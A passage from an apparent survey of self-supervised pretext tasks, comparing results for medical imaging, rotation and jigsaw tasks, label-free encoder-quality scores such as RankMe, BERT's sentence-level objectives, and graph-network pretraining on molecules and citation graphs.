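| Dye | 72.8 | 93.7 | 75.3 | 94.4 |

With only one or two labelled slides, the magnification puzzle clearly scored highest, although scores varied by several points between the three runs. With 20% of the slides labelled, the choice of task hardly mattered. The rotation results only partly support the argument. Rotation barely helped with 1% of the labels, as Koohbanani and colleagues expected, but with 10% on LNM-OSCC it raised the score by 6.9 points, more than either magnification task. Perhaps these slides also contain a hidden cue, or perhaps almost any extra task helps with that many labels.

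### Matching the task to the signal

How well newer pretext tasks transfer also depends on the kind of image. Ivezić, Pleasure and colleagues (2026), in *Pretext Matters*, compared three of them using 4.7 million ultrasound frames and over 5 million patches of tissue slides. MAE reconstructs the pixels of hidden regions, I-JEPA predicts the features of hidden regions, and DINOv3 mainly matches different views of the same image. They froze the encoders and trained small classifiers on the features.

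On tissue slides, DINOv3 was best on all five tasks. It scored an AUC of 91.4 at telling two types of lung cancer apart, against 77.1 for MAE and 54.8 for I-JEPA. On ultrasound, DINOv3 was best on five of the eight tasks, but I-JEPA was far ahead at detecting fatty liver, scoring 98.7 against 86.7 for DINOv3 and 65.9 for MAE.

Ivezić and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the relevant signs. Pathologists look at small details such as the shape of nuclei, while fatty liver changes the appearance of the whole organ. Predicting a hidden region from its surroundings makes an encoder represent how large structures continue, and I-JEPA's features grouped the liver into one region more consistently than DINOv3's. Two pathologists who reviewed the outputs without knowing which encoder had produced them found DINOv3's the easiest to interpret.

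The methods also differed in their augmentations and published settings, not only in their pretext tasks. I-JEPA's scores on tissue were often close to chance, which could mean its settings were wrong for these images. The encoders were small, and a larger one might do better with the same task.

For land-cover mapping from aerial images, Sharma and Marin (2026), in *Subimage Overlap Prediction*, used a task that does not depend on images having a right way up. The network receives an aerial image and a piece cut from it, and marks where the piece came from. Its output is a pixel map, like the land-cover map it has to produce later. Random colour changes made the task much harder. The overlap between predicted and true location fell from 0.96 to 0.81, probably because colour is one of the main ways to find the piece. Sharma and Marin report that this pretraining made later training faster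 and the final maps as good or better, especially with few labels. They started from encoders already pretrained on huge photo collections, so the task refined features that were already good.

A pretext task can be tailored to a type of image and still fail. In *Combining General and Domain-Specific Pretext Tasks for Brain MR Image Segmentation*, Nasser, Schmid and colleagues (2026) trained a network on brain scans of healthy people to predict the person's age for every point in the brain. The ages come from the study records, so the task is only loosely self-supervised, but it needs no work from radiologists. They expected it to help most with outlining the regions of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which changes with age.

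Age pretraining made the results worse. With ten labelled scans, the Dice score (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1) was 0.063 after age pretraining, 0.186 for a network trained from scratch, and 0.221 after inpainting, which isn't specific to brains. Age pretraining nearly matched training from scratch with 45 labelled scans, but never beat it. Nasser and colleagues suggest that the features that reveal a person's age differ from those that mark the borders between regions.

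Combining the two tasks worked better than either one alone when labels were scarce. The combination scored about 0.25 with ten labelled scans and 0.633 with 25, compared with 0.545 for inpainting alone with 25. With 45 or 65 labelled scans, inpainting alone was best.

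## Does success on the pretext task predict transfer?

Wallace and Hariharan trained a network to predict the rotation of colon tissue images. It almost always predicted the right angle, yet its features were worse than those of an untrained network. High pretext accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee good features, but it could still be a useful hint. That would help people who pretrain on unlabelled data, because they can measure pretext accuracy without the labels that a linear probe requires.

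Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer (2019) tested how reliable this hint is in *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*. They trained six network designs on four pretext tasks (rotation, jigsaw, patch position and Exemplar) using unlabeled ImageNet photos, then froze the features and trained classifiers on them with ImageNet labels.

### Four tasks on six networks

The six designs belong to three families. VGG19 is a plain stack of layers, each of which receives only the previous layer's output. ResNet50 has skip connections, which add the input of each unit to its output. Versions v1 and v2 differ in the order of operations inside a unit. RevNet50 is a ResNet rearranged so that the input of every unit can be calculated exactly from its output. The remaining two designs are ResNet50 v2 and RevNet50 without their final nonlinearity. When trained with human labels, the three families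 perform about equally well on ImageNet (75.0% for VGG19, 75.8% for ResNet50 v2 and 74.4% for RevNet50).

Kolesnikov and colleagues also varied the width (the number of channels in each layer) up to four times that of a standard ResNet50. The table gives the ImageNet probe accuracy for four of the designs, each at its widest.

| Network | Rotation (%) | Exemplar (%) | Patch position (%) | Jigsaw (%) |
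|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevNet50 | 53.7 | 46.4 | 45.0 | 43.7 |
| ResNet50 v2 | 47.6 | 46.6 | 46.7 | 41.3 |
| ResNet50 v1 | 43.2 | 47.7 | 50.5 | 45.4 |
| VGG19 | 22.7 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 21.1 |

Rotation was the best task on RevNet50, by seven points, and the worst on ResNet50 v1. Because of memory limits, the widest networks were not equally wide for every task, but the reversal remained when all networks were twice the standard ResNet50 width. At that width, rotation beat patch position by 5.4 points on RevNet50 and lost to it by 7.1 on ResNet50 v1. The reversal also appeared when the probe was trained on only a tenth of the ImageNet labels.

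Small design changes could greatly affect the quality of the features. The ResNet variants performed similarly on the pretext tasks, but at the same width their jigsaw features scored 45.4% for v1, 41.3% for v2 and 34.4% for v2 without its last nonlinearity.

Wider networks usually gave better features. For the rotation task on RevNet50, accuracy rose from 47.3% at the standard width to 53.7% at four times that width. A wider network also produces a longer feature vector, so Kolesnikov and colleagues separated the two effects by adding a linear layer that set the vector's length. Lengthening the vector alone raised a very thin network's accuracy from 31% to 43%, and widening the network also helped.

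### The best rotation predictor

Networks with higher pretext accuracy tended to have better features within a single design, but not across designs. The widest VGG19 predicted rotation more accurately than any other network, but its features were among the worst in the study, scoring only 22.7% on ImageNet, 31 points below those of the widest RevNet50.

To find out why, Kolesnikov and colleagues probed VGG19, ResNet50 v2 and RevNet50 at five depths. VGG19's features got worse towards the end of the network, as AlexNet's had in earlier studies, while those of the other two were best at the end. Their explanation is that late layers specialise in the pretext task and discard other information that the middle layers had captured. In VGG19, whatever a layer leaves out of its output is gone. A ResNet unit computes

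y = x + F(x)

so the input x is still part of the output, and under some conditions it can be recovered exactly. RevNet50 guarantees this. Each of its units splits x into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂), y₂ = x₂

Since y₂ is the same as x₂, subtracting F(y₂) from y₁ gives back x₁.

If preserving information is what matters, RevNet50, which preserves more of it, should learn better features than ResNet50. It did on rotation, beating ResNet50 v2 by about six points at the greatest width. It had no such general advantage on the other tasks, and on patch position it did worse than both ResNets. Kolesnikov and colleagues left open why rotation differed.

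Other evidence suggests this explanation is incomplete. VGG19 still lagged behind even when its features came from its best layer, so specialisation in the last layers can't account for its whole deficit. Misra and van der Maaten's ResNet-50 had skip connections, but its jigsaw features still got much worse in the last stage. The two studies trained and probed their networks differently, which may explain the conflict, but skip connections evidently don't always prevent the drop.

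A linear probe might also have missed information that VGG19 encoded nonlinearly. To check, Kolesnikov and colleagues replaced the probe with a small neural network that had one hidden layer. Accuracy rose only slightly, and the ranking of the networks stayed mostly the same.

### Old tasks on better networks

These results cast doubt on earlier evaluations of pretext tasks, because most early comparisons used a single network, often AlexNet, and so measured the combination of task and network. Patch position, the 2015 task, had scored 36.2% on the ImageNet probe in earlier work but reached 51.4% with a suitable network. The best self-supervised result published before then was 48.7%, from a newer method that predicts the features of image patches from those of preceding ones. Rotation rose from 38.7% to 55.4%, Exemplar from 31.5% to 46.0% and jigsaw from 34.7% to 44.6%.

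The network accounted for only part of these gains. Kolesnikov and colleagues found that a linear probe trained with stochastic gradient descent kept improving for around 500 epochs, far longer than many researchers trained theirs. Some earlier scores were probably too low because the probe had not been trained for long enough.

The objection applies more to the margins between tasks than to the overall results. With the best network for each task, rotation still came first and patch position second, as in the earlier published figures. All four tasks remained at least 19 points behind the networks trained on labels.

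### Ranking designs instead of features

Liu, Dollár and colleagues (2020), in *Are Labels Necessary for Neural Architecture Search?*, found that pretext accuracy is a good way to choose between designs, which seems to contradict the VGG19 result. They drew 500 designs at random from each of two large families, trained each design from scratch once on a pretext task and once on human labels, and compared the two rankings. The Spearman rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was typically above 0.8 for rotation, colorization and jigsaw, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

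The rankings even carried over between datasets. In one of the two families, pretext accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of about 0.8 with supervised accuracy on ImageNet. The correlation was only somewhat higher, at 0.90, for supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10, which researchers commonly use to choose designs for ImageNet.

In another experiment, a pretext task replaced the labels that an automatic search normally uses to find a good network design. After a search over 14 million ImageNet photos, the designs found with pretext tasks reached 75.7% to 75.9% accuracy when trained on ImageNet labels, compared with 75.9% for the design found with labels.

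The two studies are compatible because Liu and colleagues discarded the weights learned on the pretext task. They measured how well an architecture learns when it is retrained with labels, whereas Kolesnikov and colleagues tested the features learned on the pretext task. VGG19 fits both findings. It learned to predict rotation very well and, when trained with labels, learned object classes about as well as a ResNet, but the features it learned from rotation were not useful for recognising objects.

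Pretext accuracy can therefore help someone choose which design to train on labels later, but it is much less useful for choosing which pretrained encoder to keep. Liu and colleagues' evidence also comes from short training runs of five or ten epochs on ImageNet, which allowed them to test many designs.

### Rotation as a test of frozen features

Kolesnikov and colleagues called for other ways of choosing a model without labels. In *SelfAugment*, Reed, Metzger and colleagues (2020) proposed using a pretext task only to test an encoder trained on something else. They pretrained encoders with MoCo, a view-matching method, using many sets of augmentations. They froze each encoder, trained a single linear layer to predict rotation from its features, and used that layer's accuracy as the encoder's score. They repeated this with four-piece jigsaws and colorization. The table gives the rank correlation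 between each score and the accuracy of a linear probe trained with labels, over 61 encoders for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN (photos of house numbers) and 43 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Rotation test | Jigsaw test | Colorization test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.966 | 0.919 | 0.612 |
| SVHN | 0.948 | 0.904 | 0.806 |
| ImageNet | 0.986 | 0.881 | 0.627 |

The rotation score, which needs no labels, also predicted how well the ImageNet encoders transferred to VOC detection, COCO classification and few-label scene recognition. Its rank correlations with transfer performance were 0.968 to 0.988, slightly higher than the labelled ImageNet probe's 0.936 to 0.952.

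Pretext performance can mislead even within a single network design if the pretext task varies. When Reed and colleagues trained MoCo encoders of the same design on SVHN, each with one type of augmentation, the best features came from runs with middling training losses. Picking the run with the lowest or highest loss would have selected a mediocre encoder. Changing the augmentations changes the difficulty of the pretext task, and weak augmentations make it easy to match two views without learning much.

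Reed and colleagues also asked why rotation accuracy worked in their study when it had failed for Kolesnikov and colleagues. Across three ResNets of different sizes, their linear rotation test had a rank correlation of 0.921. On CIFAR-10, replacing the linear layer with a two-layer network improved rotation accuracy but lowered the correlation from 0.966 to 0.904. A linear layer can only use what is already in the features, whereas a larger network can learn its own way of detecting rotation, and a whole network trained on rotation can do this even more freely. This explanation is plausible, but all three ResNets have skip connections, so the test did not include a network without them, such as VGG19.

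Rotation error works less well as a target to optimise. Choosing augmentations only to minimise it gave 57.4% on the ImageNet probe. Choosing them for both low rotation error and high matching loss gave 64.4%, slightly above the 64.2% for augmentations researchers tuned using labels.

A rotation test can't work on images without a right way up. It also assumes that the encoder wasn't trained to ignore rotation, as Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) point out in *RankMe*. Misra and van der Maaten's rotation-invariant encoder would presumably score low on the test, although it beat rotation prediction by 11 points on ImageNet.

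*What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy* (2021) used rotation prediction to estimate how well a classifier will do on new, unlabelled test sets. It found a linear correlation above 0.88 between rotation accuracy and classification accuracy across test sets. This helps to predict which test sets a classifier will fail on, but it doesn't help in choosing an encoder.

### Counting the directions that features use

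Garrido and colleagues' score needs no pretext task at all. It addresses a common failure of view matching called dimensional collapse, in which the features vary along only a few directions, so that most of the vector's length is wasted. The score, called RankMe, estimates how many directions the features really use. If Z is a matrix with one row of features per photo, and σ_k is its k-th singular value, which measures how much the rows extend along the k-th direction, then

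RankMe(Z) = exp( − Σ p_k log p_k ), with p_k = σ_k / Σ σ_j

plus a tiny constant in p_k for numerical safety. If the features spread equally over 100 directions, the score is 100. If they all lie along one direction, it is 1.

A linear probe multiplies the representation matrix Z by a weight matrix and adds a constant to each class score, so the rank of its output (the number of independent directions) is at most one more than the rank of Z. If the label matrix has a higher rank than that, some error remains however well the probe trains. By this reasoning, raising the rank of Z stops helping once it exceeds the number of classes.

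Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 ResNet-50 encoders from five view-matching methods and on 11 datasets. They chose settings such as the learning rate and loss weights by picking the run with the highest RankMe score. On average, the chosen encoders were less than half a point behind those chosen with ImageNet labels.

The RankMe paper found that a high rank was necessary for good performance but not sufficient. For one method, the best encoder for recognising car models did not have the highest rank. The paper also warns against using RankMe to compare different methods, since other things besides rank affect performance.

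### Later tests of the scores

Choosing among public encoders means comparing different methods and designs, which Garrido and colleagues advised against. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) examined 260 vision models on six main datasets. Across all models, RankMe's rank correlation with probe accuracy was only 0.09 to 0.46. The correlation was much higher within a single family of designs. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.24 overall but 0.84 among ResNets and 0.60 among vision transformers.

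This resembles the pattern Kolesnikov and colleagues found for pretext accuracy, although part of the reason may be that larger models usually have longer feature vectors, which allow a higher rank. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the length of the vector, most of the strong positive correlations within families disappeared or became negative. Arputharaj and colleagues also computed the score on the encoder's output, because public releases rarely include the extra layers on which Garrido and colleagues had computed it. Among the 32 purely self-supervised models, RankMe was a significant predictor on only two of the six datasets.

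The most reliable score in their study was intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface the features lie on. A helix extends in three directions but has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number is enough to locate a point along it. Better encoders tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension. This is consistent with the argument for a high rank, since features can curve through many directions while needing few coordinates. The correlation was strongest on flower species (−0.76) and weak on scenes and satellite images (about −0.2). Among ResNets, it was not significant on four of the six datasets.

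Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IdEst*, estimated intrinsic dimension from the total length of the shortest network of lines connecting the feature vectors of n photos. For points on a d-dimensional surface, this length grows in proportion to n^((d−1)/d), so they could estimate d by measuring it for samples of increasing size. Across 33 pretrained models, the estimate's rank correlation with probe accuracy was about −0.8 on each of four datasets. Models trained on images and captions deviated most from the trend.

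They also compared label-free scores for choosing training settings. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of the encoder selected with each score from all of a method's runs. VICReg, like DINO, is a view-matching method. α-ReQ measures how quickly the spread of the features falls off from one direction to the next. LiDAR also counts directions, but uses the augmented views from training to discount variation between views of the same image.

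| Chosen by | VICReg (%) | DINO (%) | I-JEPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best run | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 |
| RankMe | 69.1 | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| LiDAR | 65.0 | 65.5 | 63.4 |
| IdEst | 65.5 | 65.5 | 66.4 |
| α-ReQ | 53.5 | 58.6 | 49.0 |
| Worst run | 37.5 | 48.4 | 49.0 |

RankMe picked the best VICReg run but did less well on the other two methods. Its success on VICReg is unsurprising because VICReg's loss rewards features that spread over many directions. IdEst picked a nearly optimal I-JEPA run, but its picks for the other two methods were each 3.6 points below the best run. α-ReQ picked the worst I-JEPA run. No score was best for all three methods, and an error of several points is as large as many of the differences between pretext tasks that researchers have argued over.

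RankMe performed similarly in a smaller test. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) compared 29 encoder configurations and found a rank correlation of 0.32 between RankMe and probe accuracy. Selecting a configuration by RankMe gave accuracy 4 points below the best on average. Correlation dimension, another estimate of dimension, had a rank correlation of 0.59 and came within 0.75 points of the best. The study used labelled results from separate runs to decide how to apply each score, so the test was not entirely label-free.

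*Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task* aims to predict how well a pretext task will transfer before the compute-intensive training. Across 115 pretext tasks, its estimates correlated with actual performance far above 0.226, the threshold for statistical significance with that many tasks. Passing that threshold shows that the relationship is real, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate enough to choose between two good tasks.

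All of these studies compare finished encoders or separate runs. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) instead examines whether the scores reveal when a single encoder gets worse during training. Kakati generated synthetic images from three known numbers, two for shape and one for energy, because nobody knows what an encoder should have learned from natural photos at each point in training. Small encoders were trained to match pairs of images that shared all three numbers. At regular intervals, Kakati measured how well a linear readout could recover the numbers from the frozen features.

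In nine of ten runs, the features encoded the three numbers and then abruptly became less informative about them, and none of these runs returned to its peak. The training loss kept falling and RankMe kept rising during the decline. Eight of the 11 label-free signals Kakati tracked scored better on the declining runs than on runs that had not declined. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss or the highest RankMe always gave an encoder from after the decline had begun, typically no better than the final one. Standard methods for detecting sudden changes detected the decline within ten epochs in at most about a third of cases.

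Doersch and Zisserman had seen a milder version of this in 2017, when Exemplar's ImageNet score fell as pretraining continued. It is unclear how common the problem is on real photos. Kakati used one image generator, small encoders and a simplified training recipe. A masked-prediction encoder trained on the same images did not decline, and the decline also disappeared when the two images in a pair had similar but not identical shapes.

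## Handcrafted tasks for text and graphs

Researchers also designed pretext tasks by hand for text and graphs. The best-known one for text asked whether one passage follows another.

### Whether two passages belong together

Google trained BERT, a language model, on two pretext tasks at once. In masked-word prediction, a program picks 15% of the words in a text and hides most of them, and the network predicts the originals from the words on both sides. In next-sentence prediction, the network receives two passages and predicts whether the second came straight after the first in the source. Half the time it did, and half the time the program took it from a random place in the corpus.

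*BERT* (Devlin et al., 2018) included next sentence prediction as a second pretraining task because many downstream tasks depend on how two pieces of text relate, which predicting words doesn't teach directly. For example, question answering requires relating a question to a passage, and natural language inference requires deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

After pretraining, BERT solved the pretext task 97% to 98% of the time. To see what the task contributed, Devlin and colleagues trained another BERT without it and fine-tuned both. Without the pretext task, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 84.9% on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and from 84.4% to 83.9% on MNLI, a natural language inference test. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the score fell from 88.5 to 87.9. Results on paraphrase and sentiment tasks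 hardly changed.

Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, repeated BERT's training and found no such loss. With next-sentence prediction, their network scored 84.0% on MNLI, 78.7 on a harder version of SQuAD and 64.2% on RACE, a set of reading questions from English exams in China. When they removed the task and trained on unbroken text from one document at a time, the scores rose to 84.7%, 79.7 and 65.6%. Only the sentiment score fell, by 0.2 points. They dropped the task from their final model.

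Liu and colleagues suspected that the original BERT experiment had removed the next-sentence loss but kept the paired input. Half of the inputs would then still have joined two unrelated passages, leaving less continuous text to learn from. Consistent with this, every score fell when they shortened the input to pairs of single sentences, probably because the network could no longer learn long-distance connections.

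Their comparison changed the input format along with the loss, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. It also left out QNLI, where Devlin and colleagues saw by far the largest drop. It does show that a good training recipe doesn't need next-sentence prediction, at least on these tests.

### Topic instead of coherence

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, proposed a reason why the task taught so little. The false pairs join passages from different documents, which usually have different topics. A network can therefore find them by comparing topics, without checking whether the second passage continues the first. Unlike a colour fringe, this shortcut is useful for many downstream tasks, but predicting hidden words already teaches a network about topic, so the second task adds little.

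Their replacement, sentence-order prediction, always uses two consecutive passages from the same document and swaps them half the time. The passages then share a topic, and the network has to predict which came first.

Lan and colleagues trained three versions of a small ALBERT model, all with masked-word prediction, and scored each one on both sentence tasks, whether or not it had trained on them. Guessing would give 50% on either task. The last column is the average score on five downstream tasks after fine-tuning.

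| Added task | Next-sentence accuracy (%) | Sentence-order accuracy (%) | Harder SQuAD | RACE (%) | Downstream average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 53.3 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 79.0 |
| Next sentence | 90.5 | 52.0 | 77.2 | 62.3 | 79.2 |
| Sentence order | 78.9 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 64.0 | 80.1 |

The network trained on next-sentence prediction was about 90% accurate at that task but did no better than chance at ordering two passages. The network trained on passage order transferred fairly well in the other direction, reaching 78.9% on next-sentence prediction. This is good evidence that the first network solved next-sentence prediction by topic alone.

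Next-sentence prediction raised the downstream average by only 0.2 points over having no sentence task, and it lowered the SQuAD score by 0.9. Predicting sentence order raised the average by 1.1 points, mostly on tasks with several sentences of input, even though the network got slightly worse at predicting hidden words (54.0% correct, against 54.9%). These gains are small and come from one model size, so the downstream scores are weaker evidence that sentence order fixes the problem with next-sentence prediction than the cross-test is that the problem exists.

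Sentence-order tasks also have shortcuts. *An Application of Pseudo-Log-Likelihoods to Natural Language Scoring* (2022) gives an example of two sentences from an archaeologist's biography that can be put in order from their dates alone. One mentions her birth in 1927 and her degree in 1949, and the other mentions a museum post from 1960 to 1971.

*Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling* (2021) tested whether models could detect documents in which a sentence from elsewhere had replaced the original. The largest ALBERT model did best on Wikipedia articles and CNN news stories, which the study attributes to sentence-order prediction. However, its accuracy dropped substantially when the test documents came from a different source than the training documents, so it had not learned a general sense of coherence. ALBERT was also pretrained on Wikipedia and may have memorised some of the sentence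 pairs.

*Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models* (2020) describes an even harder task, in which the network has to order passages several sentences apart and tell the right one from other sentences in the same paragraph, where the topic is little help.

### Many sentence tasks and a random encoder

Researchers at the time proposed many sentence-level tasks besides next-sentence prediction. Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018), in *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, compared 19 pretraining tasks and combinations of them, some with labels and some without. They trained a recurrent network (one that reads a text word by word) from scratch on each task, froze it, and trained small models on its features for the nine language tasks of the GLUE benchmark. In a second experiment, they trained BERT further on each task and then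 fine-tuned it on GLUE. The table shows average GLUE scores for some of the tasks.

| Task | New encoder, frozen | BERT trained further |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| Language modelling (predicting words) | 70.4 | – |
| Writing the next sentence | 68.7 | 75.2 |
| Choosing the word that joins two clauses | 68.6 | 78.1 |
| Writing the reply to a Reddit comment | 66.9 | 75.6 |
| Translating English to German | 68.1 | 73.9 |
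| Natural language inference, human labels | 69.1 | 79.6 |

In the first experiment, the untrained encoder scored 68.2, and training on most tasks gave about the same score. Repeated runs of this baseline varied by about 0.4 points, so the gains from training to write the next sentence or choose a connecting word could be noise. The encoder trained on Reddit replies scored 1.3 points lower than the untrained one.

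The random encoder did so well partly because the downstream models could bypass it. They also received its input word representations, which came from an already trained network. A pretext task could therefore only add what those representations did not already provide on their own.

Language modelling was the best single task, but its lead of 2.2 points came mainly from one test. The score for judging whether sentences are grammatical rose from 16.9 to 30.7, which accounts for about 1.5 of those points. Language modelling was slightly worse than the random encoder at rating how similar two sentences are. Across all the encoders, pretraining that suited one of these two tests tended not to suit the other (the scores had a correlation of −0.60).

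In the second experiment, most of the added tasks made BERT worse. Training it to write the next sentence lowered its score by 3.6 points, and when the added task involved writing text, more training data lowered the score further. Wang and colleagues suspected catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a very different task overwrites what the network had learned before. They also trained on the tasks using ELMo, an earlier language model, with its weights frozen. Learning to write the next sentence then raised the score from 70.5 to 71.7, which fits their explanation. They did little tuning for individual tasks, so some of the poor results might improve with more careful training.

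### What a graph network practises on

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links. In a molecule the nodes are atoms and the links are chemical bonds, while in a citation network the nodes are papers and each link is a citation. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, describes how a graph network processes such data. Each node starts with a vector of features, such as the type of atom. In every round, the network updates each node's vector by combining it with a summary of its neighbours' vectors:

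h_v (new) = COMBINE( h_v, AGGREGATE( h_u for every neighbour u of v ) )

After k rounds, a node's vector reflects everything within k steps of it. To describe a whole molecule, the network combines the vectors of all its atoms, for example by averaging them.

Most pretext tasks for graphs fall into a few families. In link prediction, the network learns to distinguish linked pairs of nodes from unlinked ones. In masked-feature prediction, it reconstructs the hidden features of some nodes from their neighbours. For molecules, this means guessing the type of a hidden atom, which should teach simple rules of chemistry, such as how many bonds each kind of atom forms. Matching tasks make randomly altered copies of a graph, for example by deleting links, and train the network to give the same node similar features in each copy and different nodes different features.

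### Negative transfer in molecules and proteins

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Strategies for Pre-training Graph Neural Networks*, pretrained on 2 million unlabelled molecules and fine-tuned on eight datasets of properties such as toxicity. The test molecules had core structures that did not occur in the training data, because chemists mostly want predictions for new kinds of molecule. They also ran similar experiments on protein interaction networks, with 40 downstream tasks. The table gives the average AUC, where guessing gives 50%. Infomax trains node features to match a summary of the whole graph, and context prediction matches the area around a node with the surrounding ring of the graph.

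| Pretraining | Molecules, AUC (%) | Proteins, AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 64.8 |
| Infomax | 70.3 | 64.1 |
| Link prediction | 70.3 | 65.7 |
| Masked features | 71.1 | 64.4 |
| Context prediction | 70.9 | 65.2 |
| Human labels | 70.0 | 69.0 |
| Masked features, then labels | 73.2 | 74.2 |
| Context prediction, then labels | 74.2 | 73.8 |

"Strategies for Pre-training Graph Neural Networks" is often cited for negative transfer. Its main examples come from pretraining on labels. Training on measured properties of 456,000 other molecules left the network worse than training from scratch on two of the eight molecule datasets. On proteins, pretraining on labels did worse than training from scratch on 13 of the 40 tasks. The pretext tasks did much less harm on molecules, where only two of their 32 results were below the network trained from scratch, both by 1.5 points or less. On proteins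 they barely changed performance, and Infomax and masked features were slightly below scratch on average.

Hu and colleagues attributed the results to the level at which each task trains the network. Pretext tasks on nodes can give good descriptions of atoms that don't combine into a good description of the molecule. Training on labels for whole molecules can give a good description of the molecule but poor descriptions of its atoms. Training at both levels in turn beat either alone and avoided negative transfer on the tasks they tried.

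The network's design also mattered. On molecules, pretraining on context prediction and then on labels raised the main network's score by 7.2 points. The same pretraining lowered the score of a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, from 66.8 to 60.3.

### Do the gains on molecules survive controls?

Sun, Dai and Yu (2022), in *Does GNN Pretraining Help Molecular Representation?*, doubted that the gains came from the pretext tasks. They varied the pretext task, data split, input features, amount of pretraining data and network, and found that the benefit of pretraining "can be negligible in many cases". Pretext tasks alone gave no statistically significant improvement over training from scratch. Richer handcrafted chemical features, a different data split or better training settings could each make a significant difference. The conclusion was the same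 with seven network layers instead of five.

This affects how to read the gains in Hu and colleagues' table, which used basic input features. If adding a few more chemical facts to the input helps as much as pretraining, the network may mostly be learning from the pretext task what a chemist could have supplied.

Other papers found more benefit from pretraining. *Self-Supervised Graph Transformer on Large-Scale Molecular Data* (2020) compared a large model with and without pretraining under the same settings and reports an average gain of 3.8% in AUC, with the largest gains on the smallest datasets. *MolCPT* (2022) also found that pretrained networks generally beat those trained from scratch, but it reports several cases of negative transfer. It attributes these to pretext tasks that alter molecules at random, since deleting a bond can produce a different substance and destroy the chemistry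 that the network should learn.

Wang et al. (2022), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learned Molecular Graphs*, found that features from pretrained networks captured a molecule's overall shape and substructures better than features from untrained ones. But the untrained networks kept more information about each atom's immediate surroundings, which the pretrained networks gradually lost towards their last layers.

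Much of the disagreement may come from the difference between probing and fine-tuning. In *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA*, Kulczykowski and Łabędzki (2026) pretrained an encoder on about 2.9 million molecules by making the features of fragments match those of the whole molecule. On an HIV drug benchmark, a probe on the frozen encoder had an AUC of 0.788 with pretraining and 0.665 without it, but fine-tuning removed this advantage.

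They then tested the encoder on a screen for antibiotics, in which only 1.3% of the compounds worked. On the standard split, pretraining improved the fine-tuned score by 0.041, a statistically significant gain. Across five splits, the average gain was 0.013 and no longer significant. Some of the successes in earlier work could therefore be due to a single lucky split.

The pretrained features still contained useful information. Kulczykowski and Łabędzki combined them with a fingerprint, a standard list of the substructures in a molecule, which raised the AUC on the HIV benchmark from 0.805 to 0.832. Features from an untrained encoder gave no improvement.

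### Five graph tasks on a hundred million papers

Molecule datasets are small, and most studies of other graphs pretrain and test on the same graph. In *GSTBench*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether pretext tasks transfer to new graphs after large-scale pretraining. They pretrained on a citation network with about 100 million papers and 1.6 billion links. Different graphs usually have incompatible node features, so they encoded each node's text with the language model SentenceBERT to give every graph the same kind of input.

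They kept the network designs and tests fixed and compared five methods:

- GraphMAE reconstructs masked node features.
- VGAE compresses the graph and reconstructs its links.
- Link prediction trains a small extra network to say whether two nodes share a link.
- GRACE matches altered copies of the same node.
- DGI, the Infomax method in Hu and colleagues' study, matches nodes to a summary of the graph.

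The downstream task was to classify nodes from five labelled examples per class. Five test graphs were academic (four citation networks and a set of Wikipedia articles on computer science), and three came from online shopping. The table gives the average accuracy of a linear probe on a graph convolutional network, which weights neighbours by a fixed rule. The last column also counts results for a graph attention network, which brings the total to 16 comparisons per method.

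| Pretraining | Academic graphs (%) | Shopping graphs (%) | Results below the untrained network (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random features) | 68.3 | 32.6 | – |
| GraphMAE | 71.4 | 36.3 | 2 |
| VGAE | 68.4 | 36.8 | 3 |
| Link prediction | 68.7 | 33.7 | 6 |
| GRACE | 68.4 | 32.6 | 6 |
| DGI | 67.3 | 32.1 | 10 |

Only GraphMAE helped consistently. It fell below the baseline only twice, both times by 0.1 points on Amazon product ratings. DGI was worse than no pretraining more often than not, and GRACE and link prediction hurt about as often as they clearly helped. VGAE did best on the shopping graphs. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between random sets of labelled examples.

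The procedure also favoured pretraining, because Song and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its average accuracy on the downstream graphs, which requires labels. This makes the failures more convincing but casts some doubt on the small gains.

The study suggests that GraphMAE works because it keeps the rich language-model features while learning how neighbouring nodes relate. The matching methods assume that a random change leaves a node's meaning intact, which may not hold for these graphs. The study did not test either explanation directly.

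Full fine-tuning removed the differences here too. On the academic graphs, every pretrained network scored between 71.8% and 72.0%, and the network trained from scratch scored 72.2%.

Song and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained encoders on link prediction. Pretraining with GraphMAE raised the score on academic graphs from 0.720 to 0.749, and pretraining on link prediction itself raised it to 0.739. VGAE, which also trains on links, lowered it to 0.691, probably because it scores a link by multiplying two nodes' features together, while the downstream test used a small trained network. A pretext task can therefore be almost identical to the downstream task and still give the encoder a poor starting point.

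### Pretext error on new graphs

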